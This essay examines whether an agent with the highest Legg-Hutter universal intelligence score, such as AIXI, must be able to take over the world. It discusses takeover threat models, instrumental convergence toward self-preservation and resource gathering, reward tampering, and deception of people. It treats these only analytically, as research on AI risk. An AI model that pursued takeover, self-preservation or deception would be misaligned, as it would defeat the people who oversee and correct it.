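# Whether the Highest Intelligence Scores Imply the Ability to Take Over

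## The measure, and the inference from a high score to takeover

Artificial superintelligence is a hypothetical form of artificial intelligence (AI) that would outperform people at nearly all intellectual work. Alan Turing wrote in 1951 that thinking machines would probably soon outstrip human powers, and that people should expect them to take control at some stage. A large literature now treats that prospect as a possible cause of human extinction. These arguments depend heavily on what "intelligence" means. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) defined it mathematically as an agent's average success over every environment that a computer could simulate, with simpler environments counting for more. A further question is whether an agent with the highest or nearly the highest score on this measure must also be able to plan a takeover, persuade people and acquire resources.

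### The argument and the charge of equivocation

*Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (Müller and Cannon, 2021) reconstructs the standard argument that superintelligent AI poses an existential risk to humanity. The argument has two premises. The singularity claim holds that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The orthogonality thesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom formulated in 2012, holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with any goal, so a brilliant machine might care only about making paperclips.

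Müller and Cannon accept each premise under its own sense of "intelligence" but deny that the two can be combined. Defenders of the singularity claim mean general intelligence, similar to the human kind but greater. The orthogonality thesis concerns instrumental intelligence, the skill of finding good means to a given end. If "intelligence" changes meaning between the premises, the argument is invalid even if both are true.

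Using a single meaning of intelligence in both places raises problems. A machine with general intelligence could reflect on its goals, as people do, and might give up one as silly as making paperclips, so orthogonality would need substantial new arguments. Instrumental intelligence raises a different problem. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, plays at a superhuman level but threatens nobody. To become dangerous, such a program would have to look beyond the game and realize that it could also win by bribing its opponent or killing everyone. Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out an order, with a general, who must keep working out what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle to win the war. They argue that a machine able to redefine its problem as the general does should also be able to notice that some things matter more than winning at Go, and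 any line between these two kinds of thought looks arbitrary to them.

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that goal-achieving intelligence is enough for both premises. His imagined paperclip maximiser steps outside its frame and may well reflect on its goals, but only in the service of making paperclips. It can judge whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal only by the number of paperclips that would result, and by that standard keeping its present goal is nearly always best. The exceptions are bargains. For example, the maximiser would agree to change its goal if a stronger machine threatened to smash it and offered it 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips for the change. Häggström also distinguishes being able to consider a moral proposition from coming to believe it. A superintelligent Go player can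 consider whether killing all humans has negative utility, but if "utility" means Go games won and the killing would not reduce its wins, it will correctly answer no.

Häggström acknowledges that his reply fails if objective moral truths exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and discovering them compels the agent to act on them, because the paperclip maximiser would then act morally. He is sceptical of this combination but does not rule it out. Orthogonality also remains disputed. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls paperclip scenarios highly unrealistic, on the ground that perception, learning and reasoning evolved to serve organisms' needs, which makes evolved intelligence value-laden from the start. That is a reasonable point about animals, but it is less clear how far it applies to a machine whose designers choose its objective.

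Häggström's reply to the charge of equivocation looks strong, because it supplies one meaning of "intelligence" on which a person could assert both premises. But it makes the argument depend more on the singularity claim. Häggström writes that a high enough level of instrumental intelligence is just what a machine needs to fill the world with paperclips, because such intelligence is by definition good at achieving goals. Whether that conclusion follows from the definition depends on exactly what the definition covers.

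A formal measure seems to solve this problem, because once "intelligence" stands for one number, its meaning cannot change between premises. Müller and Cannon cite Legg and Hutter's informal definition, an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", as an example of the instrumental notion, and Legg and Hutter turned that phrase into an equation. The equation covers every kind of task a computer can simulate, which is the breadth the singularity claim seems to need. Orthogonality comes close to being a theorem for the highest-scoring agent: *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) replaces that agent's reward with any continuous utility function over its possible histories and shows that an optimal policy still exists. The measure is still in use. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report whose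 authors include Legg and Hutter, takes it as the formal grounding for its notion of superintelligence, though it adds that this is not meant literally. The singularity claim remains to be judged, which requires knowing how the number is calculated.

### Building the score

Legg and Hutter define an environment as a program that takes each of an agent's actions and returns an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. A policy is a rule that determines the agent's next action, or the probabilities of its possible actions, after every possible history of actions and observations. The score depends only on the policy, so it makes no difference whether a neural network, a lookup table or a person pressing keys produces the actions.

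Their example is a game with two coins. In each round the player guesses how many heads will come up and wins a dollar for a correct guess. The best policy with fair coins is to guess 1 every time, which is right half the time, but if the coins are biased, another guess may be better. An intelligent player would notice the bias after some rounds and switch.

The value V of a policy in a given environment is the total reward it can expect there. This total could be infinite if rewards continue forever, so Legg and Hutter admit only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1. The coin game meets this limit if a correct guess in round *k* pays 2<sup>−k</sup> dollars. Guessing 1 every time then has a value of 1/2, and guessing 2 every time has a value of 1/4. The more usual way to keep the total finite is to discount later rewards at a fixed rate, but any fixed rate limits how far ahead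 an agent looks, and some tasks require looking further. A discount factor of 0.95, for example, makes an agent look only about 20 rounds ahead.

An agent has a different value in each environment, and there are infinitely many environments, so an average needs weights. Legg and Hutter base theirs on Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a more complicated polynomial fits the same four numbers and continues with 58. Legg and Hutter measure simplicity with Kolmogorov complexity, K, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a given object. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop prints it, while a long random string has no description much shorter than itself. Program lengths depend on the reference machine, the universal Turing machine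 that runs the programs. Changing the machine shifts K by at most a constant, but it changes the weights.

Each environment μ gets the weight 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup>, so every extra bit of complexity halves the weight. The universal intelligence score of a policy π is then

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

where E is the set of all computable environments with bounded total reward. The reference machine accepts only programs of which none is the beginning of another, and for such programs the weights add up to at most 1. The score therefore lies between 0 and 1.

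As a toy example, suppose there are only three environments, whose shortest programs are 0, 10 and 110, so K is 1, 2 and 3 bits respectively. Any realistic environment would need far more bits. Agent A masters the simplest environment and earns nothing in the most complex one, while agent B does fairly well in all three.

| K of the environment | Weight | Value for A | Value for B | A's weighted value | B's weighted value |
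|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 bit | 0.500 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.500 | 0.300 |
| 2 bits | 0.250 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.200 | 0.150 |
| 3 bits | 0.125 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.000 | 0.100 |
| Score | | | | **0.700** | **0.550** |

The highest possible score here is 0.875. Because of the weights, A scores higher than B even though A fails completely in the 3-bit environment.

Legg and Hutter check the full measure against several simple agents. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, gets a very low score because it can only play chess, which is one environment among infinitely many. A crude learner that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward scores higher, since almost every environment has some regularity it can exploit. Planning also raises an agent's score, at least on the scale of their playground slide example, where an agent can rest at the foot of the slide for a small reward, or climb for no reward and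 collect a larger one on the way down. Two rounds of climbing and sliding earn more than five times as much reward as two rounds of rest, but an agent that considers only the next reward will never climb.

### AIXI, the agent at the top

The weight 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> can also be read as the probability, before an agent has observed anything, that it is in environment μ. Combining all computable environments with these weights gives the universal mixture, and an agent's score is its expected total reward under that mixture. If the weights add up to less than 1, the shortfall counts as no reward. AIXI is the agent that maximises this expected reward. Hutter devised AIXI first, and he and Legg later derived the score from it. AIXI takes the universal mixture as its starting beliefs, updates them by Bayes' rule after each observation, and picks the action with the highest expected reward across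 all possible futures.

Suppose that in the toy case, an observation rules out the 1-bit environment and fits the other two equally well. The 2-bit environment started with twice the weight of the 3-bit one, so their probabilities are now 2/3 and 1/3. Going left would earn 0.9 in the 2-bit environment and nothing in the 3-bit one, an expected reward of 0.60. Going right would earn 0.5 in the 2-bit environment and 0.9 in the 3-bit one, an expected reward of about 0.63. An agent built like AIXI goes right, even though going left is better in the more probable environment.

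AIXI has the highest score by definition. Genewein and colleagues explain that no other agent has a higher expected reward under the universal mixture, but that AIXI does not earn the highest reward in every environment. No computer can run AIXI, because no program can compute K in general. Real machines could at best come close, so one has to distinguish the exact maximum from a near-maximum, a score within some small margin of it. Legg and Hutter describe a very high scorer fairly modestly, as an agent that must do well in most simple environments and reasonably well in many complex ones.

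### From a high score to control of the world

Takeover abilities are the skills and means an agent would need to gain lasting control against human resistance: planning, persuading people and acquiring resources. The full inference from the score to these abilities is as follows.

1. The agent has the highest universal intelligence score, or one close to it.
2. By the definition of the score, the agent's expected reward is high on average over all computable environments, with more weight on the simpler ones.
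3. This world, together with a reward for gaining lasting control of it, is a computable environment and so contributes to that average.
4. *(Usually unstated.)* An agent with so high an average also succeeds in this world, against people who resist it.
5. Success of that kind takes planning, persuasion and the acquisition of resources.
6. Therefore the agent has the takeover abilities.

The conclusion concerns only what the agent could do. On whether it would want to take over, writers on AI risk usually rely on instrumental convergence, the thesis that nearly any final goal gives an intelligent agent reason to preserve itself and gather resources.

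Step 2 only restates the formula. Step 3 assumes that a computer could in principle simulate the physical world. Legg and Hutter know of no evidence against this assumption, and Genewein and colleagues call it widely accepted, though they note that the physicist Roger Penrose doubts it. Human conflict does not obviously fall outside the formalism. *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, an early paper on AIXI, includes strategic games among the cases AIXI covers and notes that game theory can also describe political and economic competition.

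The argument depends mostly on step 4, which writers who work with these formal agents treat differently. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2020) cites Legg and Hutter in explaining why a sufficiently advanced reinforcement learner, a system that learns from rewards, could count as generally intelligent. It then describes what such an agent could do to its own reward if it managed to take over the world and neutralise the people who threatened it, which leaves step 4 open. In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022), Cohen, Hutter and Osborne explicitly assume something very like step 4. One of their numbered assumptions is that a sufficiently advanced agent is likely to beat a suboptimal one in a game, if winning is possible. The University of Oxford's public summary of their work, *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*,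 presents it as a conclusion, subject to two assumptions, that an advanced agent would outcompete people for resources such as energy.

The words "likely" and "if winning is possible" matter because a guarantee of victory is hard to defend. *Exploring the Constraints on Artificial General Intelligence* (2022) defines a "superhuman" machine as one that a human never outperforms in any game. It proves that no machine can meet this standard if a rational human player knows the machine's strategy and the machine cannot predict the human's.

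Legg and Hutter consider it intelligent to take the actions most likely to succeed given what one knows, even if they sometimes fail. In one of their examples, a stranger lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or No?". The player gets the note for answering "Yes". After a dozen rounds, any intelligent player answers "Yes" again, but in the thirteenth round the stranger shoots anyone who does. A less intelligent player who never noticed the pattern might say "No" and live. The same paper nonetheless describes agents with very high scores as extremely powerful and general, based on proofs that AIXI comes to perform optimally in any environment where a general agent can.

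Step 4 may express either of two claims, and they need different support. Taken as entailment, it means that *every* possible agent with the score in question would succeed. One agent with the score and without the abilities is enough to refute that, even if nobody would ever build such an agent. Taken as evidence, it means only that agents with high scores are more likely to have takeover abilities than agents in general:

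$$P(\text{takeover abilities} \mid \text{high score}) > P(\text{takeover abilities})$$

A single odd counterexample barely weakens this claim. Its strength depends on how common such exceptions are among the agents people actually build, and on how much the score raises the probability.

Legg and Hutter note that IQ scores are a good predictor of academic performance, but a person with a very high IQ could, without contradiction, fail every exam. Psychologists know that IQ and academic performance are correlated because they have tested many people. Nobody has comparable data for the universal intelligence score, and nobody can collect it directly because K is not computable. Legg and Hutter present the score as a definition, not a practical test, and any test based on it could try an agent in only finitely many environments. Evidence about real systems therefore has to come from other measurements,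 along with a reason to think they track the score.

Someone who says that a superintelligence could *by definition* take over needs a high score to entail that ability, but someone arguing for precautions needs only evidence of it, and perhaps not very strong evidence, given what is at stake.

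## What a nearly maximal score leaves open

A nearly maximal score does not entail takeover abilities, because complete failure in one environment costs an agent almost nothing.

### The price of failing on Earth

An agent that went from complete success to complete failure in a single environment μ would lower its score by at most that environment's weight, 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup>. Suppose the shortest program for our world, together with a reward for gaining lasting control of it, is 1,000 bits long. Failure there would lower the score by at most 2<sup>−1000</sup>, or about 10<sup>−301</sup>, so the score would first change around the 301st decimal place.

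Strictly speaking, no agent can fail in only one environment, because many environments look alike at the start. An agent that gives up when it sees a certain picture gives up in every environment where that picture appears, and a sound counterexample has to count all those losses.

Take a policy that copies AIXI with one exception. If the first 1,000 bits of its observations match a fixed string that an agent on Earth would receive, such as the opening of a compressed star map, it does nothing for ever after. This "idler" earns exactly what AIXI earns until the string is complete, and from then on it can lose at most 1. Hence

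$$\Upsilon(\text{AIXI}) - \Upsilon(\text{idler}) \le P(\text{string})$$

where P is the probability, under the universal mixture, that AIXI receives the string. The probabilities of all 2<sup>1000</sup> possible strings add up to at most 1, so fewer than one string in a thousand can have a probability above 2<sup>−990</sup>. The exceptions are mostly strings with some strong regularity, such as a row of zeros. A well-compressed star map has little regularity left, so the loss should be no more than about 2<sup>−990</sup>, or 10<sup>−298</sup>. Earth might first appear to an agent in many ways, but the policy could idle at any of a trillion trillion such strings and still lose no more than about 10<sup>−274</sup>.

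On Earth the idler does nothing, even when controlling the planet would bring it reward. So an agent can have a nearly maximal average score over all environments and still fail in this one. This doesn't show that an agent with exactly the maximum score could fail here, because the idler scores a tiny amount below the maximum.

A defender might reply that the idler has the abilities needed for takeover but doesn't use them, since it still contains all of AIXI. The measure doesn't support this distinction, because it depends only on what an agent does. The reply is somewhat plausible in ordinary language, where a strong man who refuses to lift a box is still strong, but it is much less plausible for an agent that has no unused abilities.

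### A table of opening moves

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, describe such an agent. They use a version of the score that discounts later rewards: the reward at step t counts with a factor γ<sub>t</sub>, and Γ<sub>t</sub> is the sum of these factors from step t onwards. Two policies that make the same first k moves expect the same reward over those moves. In every environment, therefore, their values differ by at most

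$$\frac{\Gamma_{k+1}}{\Gamma_1}$$

which is the share of the total discount weight that falls after move k. This share shrinks towards zero as k grows.

Their Theorem 11 follows almost immediately. A policy can use a lookup table for AIXI's first k moves, with one entry for each history that could arise, and then repeat some arbitrary action forever. Its score is within Γ<sub>k+1</sub>/Γ<sub>1</sub> of the maximum. Any finite table is computable, so computable policies can score arbitrarily close to the maximum, although none reaches it.

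With a constant discount factor of 0.95, the share is 0.95<sup>k</sup>. A table of 90 moves comes within 0.01 of the top score, and one of 270 moves comes within a millionth. If each move takes a second, the 90-move table runs out after 90 seconds, and the agent presses the same key from then on.

A measure that gives more weight to later rewards needs a longer table. With a discount factor of 0.999999, coming within 0.01 of the maximum score takes about 4.6 million moves, or 53 days at one move a second, and a table that copied AIXI for that long might well do damage on Earth. But the two constructions can be combined by replacing the entries for Earth with "do nothing", which, by the earlier calculation, lowers the score by almost nothing more. The resulting table has no unused abilities, since it contains no instructions for getting anything done on Earth.

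The conclusion also holds for Legg and Hutter's original score, which caps total reward instead of discounting it. Because the total is finite, the expected reward after move k in each environment approaches zero as k grows, and so does the weighted sum over all environments. But the table may have to be extremely long, since a very short program can describe an environment that gives no reward before move 10<sup>100</sup>.

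Nobody could build these tables. A table covering 90 moves would need about 10<sup>27</sup> entries even if the agent could receive only two different signals, and no general procedure exists for computing AIXI's moves to fill it in. Leike and Hutter prove only that such policies exist. Their proof is enough to refute the claim that a nearly maximal score implies the ability to take over, but we can infer little from it about machines that people might make.

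Agents with equal scores can also perform very differently over finite stretches of time. Alexander and Pedersen, in *Explicit Legg-Hutter intelligence calculations which suggest non-Archimedean intelligence*, imagine a Garden of Eden in which an agent keeps a reward of 1 until it takes a forbidden action. One agent has a 1% chance of taking that action each turn, and another has a 99% chance. Over infinitely many turns both are certain to take it, so both have an expected total of 0, although the first has a 60% chance of lasting fifty turns and the second will probably not last one. They construct a reference machine on which the contributions of all other environments cancel out for these agents, so their scores are also equal. The machine is artificial, but they conjecture that more familiar machines contain similar cases.

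### The combined weight of complex environments

Since each complex environment has so little weight, complex environments might seem to hardly matter even together. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (Alexander, 2019) objects that an agent's performance in environments with a complexity of at most 100 bits almost completely determines its score, although almost all environments are more complex than that. *Measuring universal intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo and Dowe, 2010) estimates that the 16 or so environments of at most 4 bits carry about 95% of the weight. *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2008) claims only that finitely many environments determine all but an arbitrarily small part of the score.

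Hibbard is certainly right, because the weights have a finite sum, as *Around Kolmogorov complexity* (2015) shows in a few lines, and the tail of any finite sum eventually becomes negligible. But this does not settle where the tail becomes negligible. The two bolder claims seem to assume that the total weight of the remaining environments halves with every extra bit, as the weight of a single environment does. (One half, a quarter, an eighth and a sixteenth do add up to 94%.)

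This assumption is wrong, because the number of environments grows almost as fast as their weights shrink. The mathematician Gregory Chaitin proved a counting theorem, which *New Applications of the Incompressibility Method* restates: of the 2<sup>m</sup> strings of m bits, at least a fixed fraction have the highest complexity possible for their length. That highest value is m + K(m), give or take a constant, because a program for a patternless string has to contain the string and also mark where it ends. Each string gives rise to an environment of about the same complexity, for example one that displays the string and then pays for a correct keystroke. Constants aside, these environments together weigh

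$$2^m \times 2^{-(m+K(m))} = 2^{-K(m)}$$

The m cancels, so the total weight depends only on how many bits it takes to describe the number m. A million has a short description, of about 29 bits in a simple code. Environments with a complexity of around a million bits therefore have a combined weight of roughly one in 500 million, although each weighs only about 10<sup>−301,030</sup>.

Summing these totals over every m above a cutoff shows roughly how slowly the tail shrinks. The table below uses the bound from *Around Kolmogorov complexity* that describing a number m takes at most about log m + 2 log log m bits, with base-2 logarithms.

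| Cutoff (bits) | Weight of one environment at the cutoff | Combined weight of all environments above it, constants aside |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10<sup>−30</sup> | 10% |
| 1,000 | 10<sup>−301</sup> | 7% |
| 1,000,000 | 10<sup>−301,030</sup> | 3.5% |
| 10<sup>100</sup> | too small to write out | 0.2% |

The true combined weights are at least some fixed fraction of those in the last column. That fraction depends on the reference machine and could be small.

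The combined weight eventually exceeds any computable function that falls to zero. If f is such a function, then for each i a short program can find the first number at which f has dropped below 4<sup>−i</sup>. Describing that number takes a constant number of bits more than describing i, so the environments of about that complexity weigh at least a constant divided by i<sup>2</sup>, up to logarithmic factors. For large i this is far more than 4<sup>−i</sup>, so the combined weight exceeds f. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* applies the same mathematics to time. If the reward at step k is weighted by 2<sup>−K(k)</sup>, an agent's effective horizon grows faster than any computable function.

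Alexander's remark may still be true on some reference machines, since the unknown constants could give all environments above 100 bits little combined weight. But small individual weights do not support the remark. An agent that failed in every complex environment might lose a noticeable part of its score, so an agent with a nearly maximal score probably has to do well in complex environments as a group.

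This is weaker evidence about takeover than one might hope, because the environments in the counting argument are mostly random strings with an easy task attached. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe point out that an environment can take many bits to describe and still be easy. One of their examples has no pattern for its first 1,000 rounds and then repeats them forever, which an agent with a good memory can learn. In another, one sequence of n actions leads to something complicated and all others lead to something simple, so an agent that acts at random has a 1 in 2<sup>n</sup> chance of ever reaching the hard part. They conclude that most of the score comes from extremely simple patterns. I would put it more weakly, given how heavy the tail is, but the weight of complex environments is clearly not the same as the weight of difficult ones.

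### How complex our world is

The figure of 1,000 bits for our world was an assumption, and someone could defend the inference by arguing that the true figure is much smaller. Hutter (2009), in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*, notes that the standard model of particle physics describes all known phenomena except gravity and has only about 20 unexplained numbers. If each took nine decimal digits, they would need about 600 bits, and the equations would add more. A deeper theory might derive some of the numbers and so need fewer bits.

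However, an environment has to produce what the agent observes, and the laws of physics alone do not determine that. Hutter argues that a theory of everything cannot be used for prediction until the observer's location is added. His most extreme example is the string made by writing 1, 2, 3 and so on in binary. A tiny program prints it, and it contains every finite string, including a complete record of our universe if that record is finite. But specifying where the record is in the string takes as many bits as writing the record out. *Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind* (2014) gives the resulting rule, which is to minimise the length of the theory plus the length of the description of the observer's location.

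Parts of the location take few bits to specify. Picking one galaxy out of a billion takes 30 bits, and so does picking one star out of a billion. Picking the third planet of eight takes 3 more, and picking a particular second in the 13.8 billion years since the big bang takes 59. But the program must also specify which physical signals count as the agent's observations and actions, and it must define "lasting control of the world" in terms that a simulation of particles could check. That definition might well be longer than everything else together, and nobody knows the total length.

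The argument hardly depends on how many bits our world takes. At 100 bits its weight would be about 10<sup>−30</sup>, and at 50 bits about 10<sup>−15</sup>. For its weight to reach even 0.01, the whole program, including physics, location and reward, would have to fit into six bits, which is possible only with a reference machine chosen for the purpose. The simplicity of physical law therefore does not make a nearly maximal score imply the ability to take over.

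### An agent built to fail

A better reply is that the idler is contrived. Its description is AIXI's description plus the string that makes it stop, which adds about 1,000 bits. If one weighted possible agents by simplicity, as the score weights environments, the idler would be about 2<sup>−1000</sup> times as probable as AIXI. Weighting by simplicity is why failure on Earth barely lowers the score, and it would also make agents that fail only on Earth extremely rare.

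This reply succeeds only for the evidential claim. Even there, people might still build a contrived machine, since a designer who wanted one that was capable but harmless might deliberately include something like the idler's exception.

The evidential claim depends mainly on ordinary kinds of failure. A real system is unlikely to fail only on Earth. It might more plausibly be weak in a whole family of environments, such as all those that contain many other agents who learn and resist. That weakness would lower its score by up to the family's combined weight, which nobody has calculated. The result about the tail shows that one cannot infer this weight from the tiny weights of the members, so it might be 10<sup>−3</sup> or 10<sup>−30</sup>. A score close enough to the top rules out a general weakness against opponents if the combined weight is large, but if it is tiny, even an uncontrived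 agent could have that weakness and still score very close to the top.

### Changing the weights

Several authors have proposed different weights, mostly to make the measure a better test of intelligence. Hibbard argues that simplicity suits answers better than questions. Occam's razor favours short explanations, but the environments in this measure are questions, and those with longer programs are harder, so they arguably deserve more weight. He also notes that the weights must still approach zero as complexity grows, because there are infinitely many environments and the total weight is finite.

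Hibbard's remedy is to use a finite set of environments. Each is a machine whose number of internal states has a lower bound, to exclude trivial cases, and an upper bound, to keep the set finite. More complex machines can then have more weight. But Hibbard proves that if all machines with the same number of states count equally, and no machine ever returns to an earlier state, every agent gets the same score, because agents can learn nothing about the future from past experience. He therefore suggests generating environments from programs of limited length in an ordinary programming language, with numerical operations that make the environments resemble the physical world.

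This would probably make a high score better evidence about physical tasks. A high score still would not imply the ability to take over, because the number of environments is still vast. With two possible actions, two observations and two rewards, there are already about 10<sup>32</sup> different machines with ten states. If they are weighted equally, failing in one of them lowers the score by about 10<sup>−32</sup>.

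Hernández-Orallo and Dowe want a test that can be run in practice, so they replace K with a computable measure that adds the logarithm of an environment's slowest response time to the length of its program. They average over a finite sample of environments, let rewards range from −1 to 1 so that random play earns zero on average, and adapt the difficulty to the agent. These changes make the score easier to estimate and give harder environments more influence. But a finite sample is very unlikely to include anything like our world. The test also admits only environments in which the agent's actions can always affect its rewards. A world in which people can permanently switch the agent off breaks that rule, so the test excludes the kind of conflict at issue in a takeover.

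Alexander's alternative drops numerical weights and lets environments vote on which of two agents is more intelligent. He settles the vote with an ultrafilter, a mathematical device that fixes which infinite sets of voters count as majorities. In the versions where no single environment dictates the result, no finite set of environments can change it. So if each environment votes once, failing only in our world does not affect an agent's ranking.

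Choosing different computable weights can raise our world's share only by a limited factor. *Random semicomputable reals revisited* (2011) relies on the fact that any computable weights with a finite sum stay below a constant multiple of the universal weights. This limit also applies to the weights Hernández-Orallo and Dowe mention, which decline very slowly and still add up to 1. The constant is roughly 2 to the power of the length of the program that computes the new weights. To raise our world's weight from 2<sup>−1000</sup> to something noticeable, that program would need about 1,000 bits, and in effect it would have to contain a description of our world.

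One can put the description in deliberately. To measure how powerful an agent would be in our universe, the forum post *Modifying Universal Intelligence Measure* proposes starting from the simplicity weights and updating them on data about the universe. A comment there points to the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who defines "pragmatic general intelligence" as the capability to achieve goals in environments, relative to given prior distributions over both. If those distributions favour Earth, and favour goals that control of it would serve, the idler gets a low score and the inference becomes much stronger.

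Of these changes of weight, only this one comes close to restoring the implication. But the score now largely measures how well an agent does on Earth, so a high score implies success there mostly because the definition already includes it. Nobody could establish that a machine had such a score without first learning how it would do against people. And since the score no longer measures success across all computable environments, evidence of general problem-solving ability does not automatically show that a machine would score highly.

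In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Dominitz and Manski, economists who study decisions under uncertainty, object to the simplicity weighting itself. They find "simplicity" too vague to rely on this heavily, and they know of no serious foundation for the belief that simpler environments are more likely to be real. They grant that there are good reasons to prefer simple models in machine learning, but those reasons concern computation and reliable prediction from limited data. Scientists find simple and complex things side by side at every scale, from particles and galaxies to people and nations.

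If they are right, there is much less reason to treat the score as *the* measure of intelligence, and a high score is weaker evidence of success in the real world. But rejecting one set of weights does not supply another that favours Earth. Dominitz and Manski discuss two criteria that need no weights. Maximin ranks actions by their worst outcome in any possible environment. Minimax regret compares each action with the best available one in each environment, and ranks actions by their largest shortfall.

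Neither worst outcome nor largest regret can rank agents over all computable environments. Every agent's worst outcome is zero, because some environments never give any reward. Every agent's largest regret is also as bad as it can be, because for any first move, some environment gives no reward to agents who make it and full reward to agents who make a different one. Choosing at random does not help, because other environments give a reward only for a long password.

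Both criteria therefore need a shorter list of possible environments, and Dominitz and Manski regard the ability to draw up a realistic list as a large part of intelligence. If the list includes Earth and people who resist, minimax regret closes the loophole, because an agent with low maximum regret must do nearly as well as possible in every environment on the list, however little weight that environment has. But "as well as possible" means as well as any agent could do from the same position, so if no policy could win from there, an agent can have zero regret on Earth and still lose.

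## What the exact maximum guarantees

The idler and the lookup table both score slightly below the maximum. An agent with exactly the maximum score is therefore the best case for the claim that the highest score implies the ability to take over.

### Optimal after every history

Suppose AIXI reaches a history h with probability P(h) under the universal mixture, and a different plan from there would earn δ more reward by AIXI's updated beliefs. An agent that switched to that plan after h but otherwise copied AIXI would outscore AIXI by P(h) × δ. No agent can outscore AIXI, so δ must be zero, which rules out even the idler's tiny loss. Leike and Hutter's definition of an optimal policy already requires the highest possible value after every history.

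AIXI therefore cannot give up when it recognises Earth. If its updated beliefs describe the planet correctly, some plan would probably win lasting control, and control would bring more reward than anything else, AIXI follows such a plan, persuading people and gathering resources if the plan requires it.

No real machine can have this guarantee, since none reaches the exact maximum. Even for AIXI, "optimal" means optimal according to its own beliefs, which may be wrong about Earth in ways it never discovers.

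### What AIXI never tries

AIXI learns to predict the results of the actions it takes. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, use a standard bound on its prediction errors. In an environment of K bits that never cuts the agent off, the expected squared errors add up, over all time, to at most about 0.69 × K. For an environment of 1,000 bits, the total is below 700, so the errors must eventually shrink toward zero. But the bound covers only the actions AIXI takes, and AIXI generally does not learn the value of actions it hasn't tried.

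*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) gives an example that amounts to a choice between two buttons. Button A always gives a reward of 0.5. Button B either gives 0 before some unknown step and 1 from then on, or always gives 0. The agent starts with even odds that B always gives 0, and considers early starting steps likelier than late ones. With a discount factor of 0.9, pressing B once at the start and switching to A if B gives 0 is worth 0.5875, against 0.5 for always pressing A, so some exploration is worthwhile. But if the agent tries B at step 100 and gets 0, the probability that B always gives 0 rises to 102/103, and another try is worth at most about 0.455. The agent then presses A forever, even if B starts giving 1 at step 101.

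Laurent Orseau calls this the "good enough effect", and *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) presents his proof that it affects every agent that plans optimally from a mixture of all computable environments. For any such agent, there is an environment in which its value stays exactly 1/2 below the best possible from some step onwards. The agent's own policy explores too little, though the agent would learn enough to act optimally if another policy did the exploring.

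An AIXI on Earth that earned a steady reward by cooperating with people might likewise never find out how well deception or resistance would have worked. It could learn something by watching others deceive and resist, but Genewein and colleagues point out that watching may not be enough to learn how to make decisions. An onlooker may hear a negotiator's offer without knowing the private information behind it, and so misjudge what would happen if he made the same offer himself.

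### A prior that enforces a dogma

Whether AIXI explores at all depends on its starting beliefs, which depend on the reference machine. Leike and Hutter show how far a bad choice of machine can distort its behaviour. For any computable policy π, the dogma, they construct a universal mixture under which AIXI follows π.

1. Define an environment ν that behaves exactly like the ordinary universal mixture ξ for as long as the agent follows π. At the first departure from π, the agent goes to "hell", which means zero reward forever.
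2. Choose a small number ε, here 0.01, and form the new mixture

$$\xi' = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi$$

3. Check that ξ′ is a legitimate universal mixture. Every environment in ξ keeps a positive weight, although only 1/200 of what it had before, and the total weight is below 1.
4. Update on experience. While the agent conforms, ν and ξ predict the same observations, so no evidence can favour one over the other. Their relative weights stay at 1/(1 + ε) and ε/(1 + ε), or about 0.9901 and 0.0099.

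If conforming is worth v under ξ, the agent's choice looks like this:

| | Weight | Value of conforming | Value of departing |
|---|---|---|---|
| ν, with hell for departures | 0.9901 | v | 0 |
| ξ, the ordinary mixture | 0.0099 | v | at most 1 |
| **Expected value** | | **v** | **at most 0.0099** |

Departing is worth at most 0.0099 overall, even if it would bring the largest possible reward under ξ. The agent therefore conforms as long as conforming is worth more than 0.01, and while it conforms it never gets the evidence that would show that the threat is empty.

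Suppose the dogma is "do nothing". The agent with the exact maximum score on this machine acts optimally after every history, judged by its own beliefs. On Earth, it does nothing unless it expects almost no reward there.

That exception matters for takeover because, if the reward on Earth came only from controlling it, an agent that knew this might expect almost nothing from idleness and so abandon the dogma. An ε much smaller than 0.01 can prevent this if the agent cares only about a fixed number of steps. There are then finitely many histories to consider, and idleness has some positive value after each of them, because ξ always leaves some chance of reward. An ε below the smallest of these values keeps the agent idle for its whole lifetime. Leike and Hutter conclude that, with a finite lifetime, every policy is the policy of some AIXI.

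The indifference prior is an even stranger construction, for agents with finite lifetimes. In the simplest case, the agent has two possible actions and a lifetime of m steps. Every program on the new machine begins with m extra bits, and each bit determines whether the machine swaps the two actions at that step. Every pattern of swaps has equal weight, so no action has a better expected result than another. All policies therefore tie for the exact maximum, including one that does nothing and one that acts at random.

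### Stupid AIXIs and clever idlers

Three corollaries apply these constructions to the intelligence score. Corollary 13 keeps the measure fixed and changes the agent. For any choice of measure, some AIXI built on another reference machine scores arbitrarily close to the minimum. The construction takes a computable policy that scores near the minimum and makes it the dogma.

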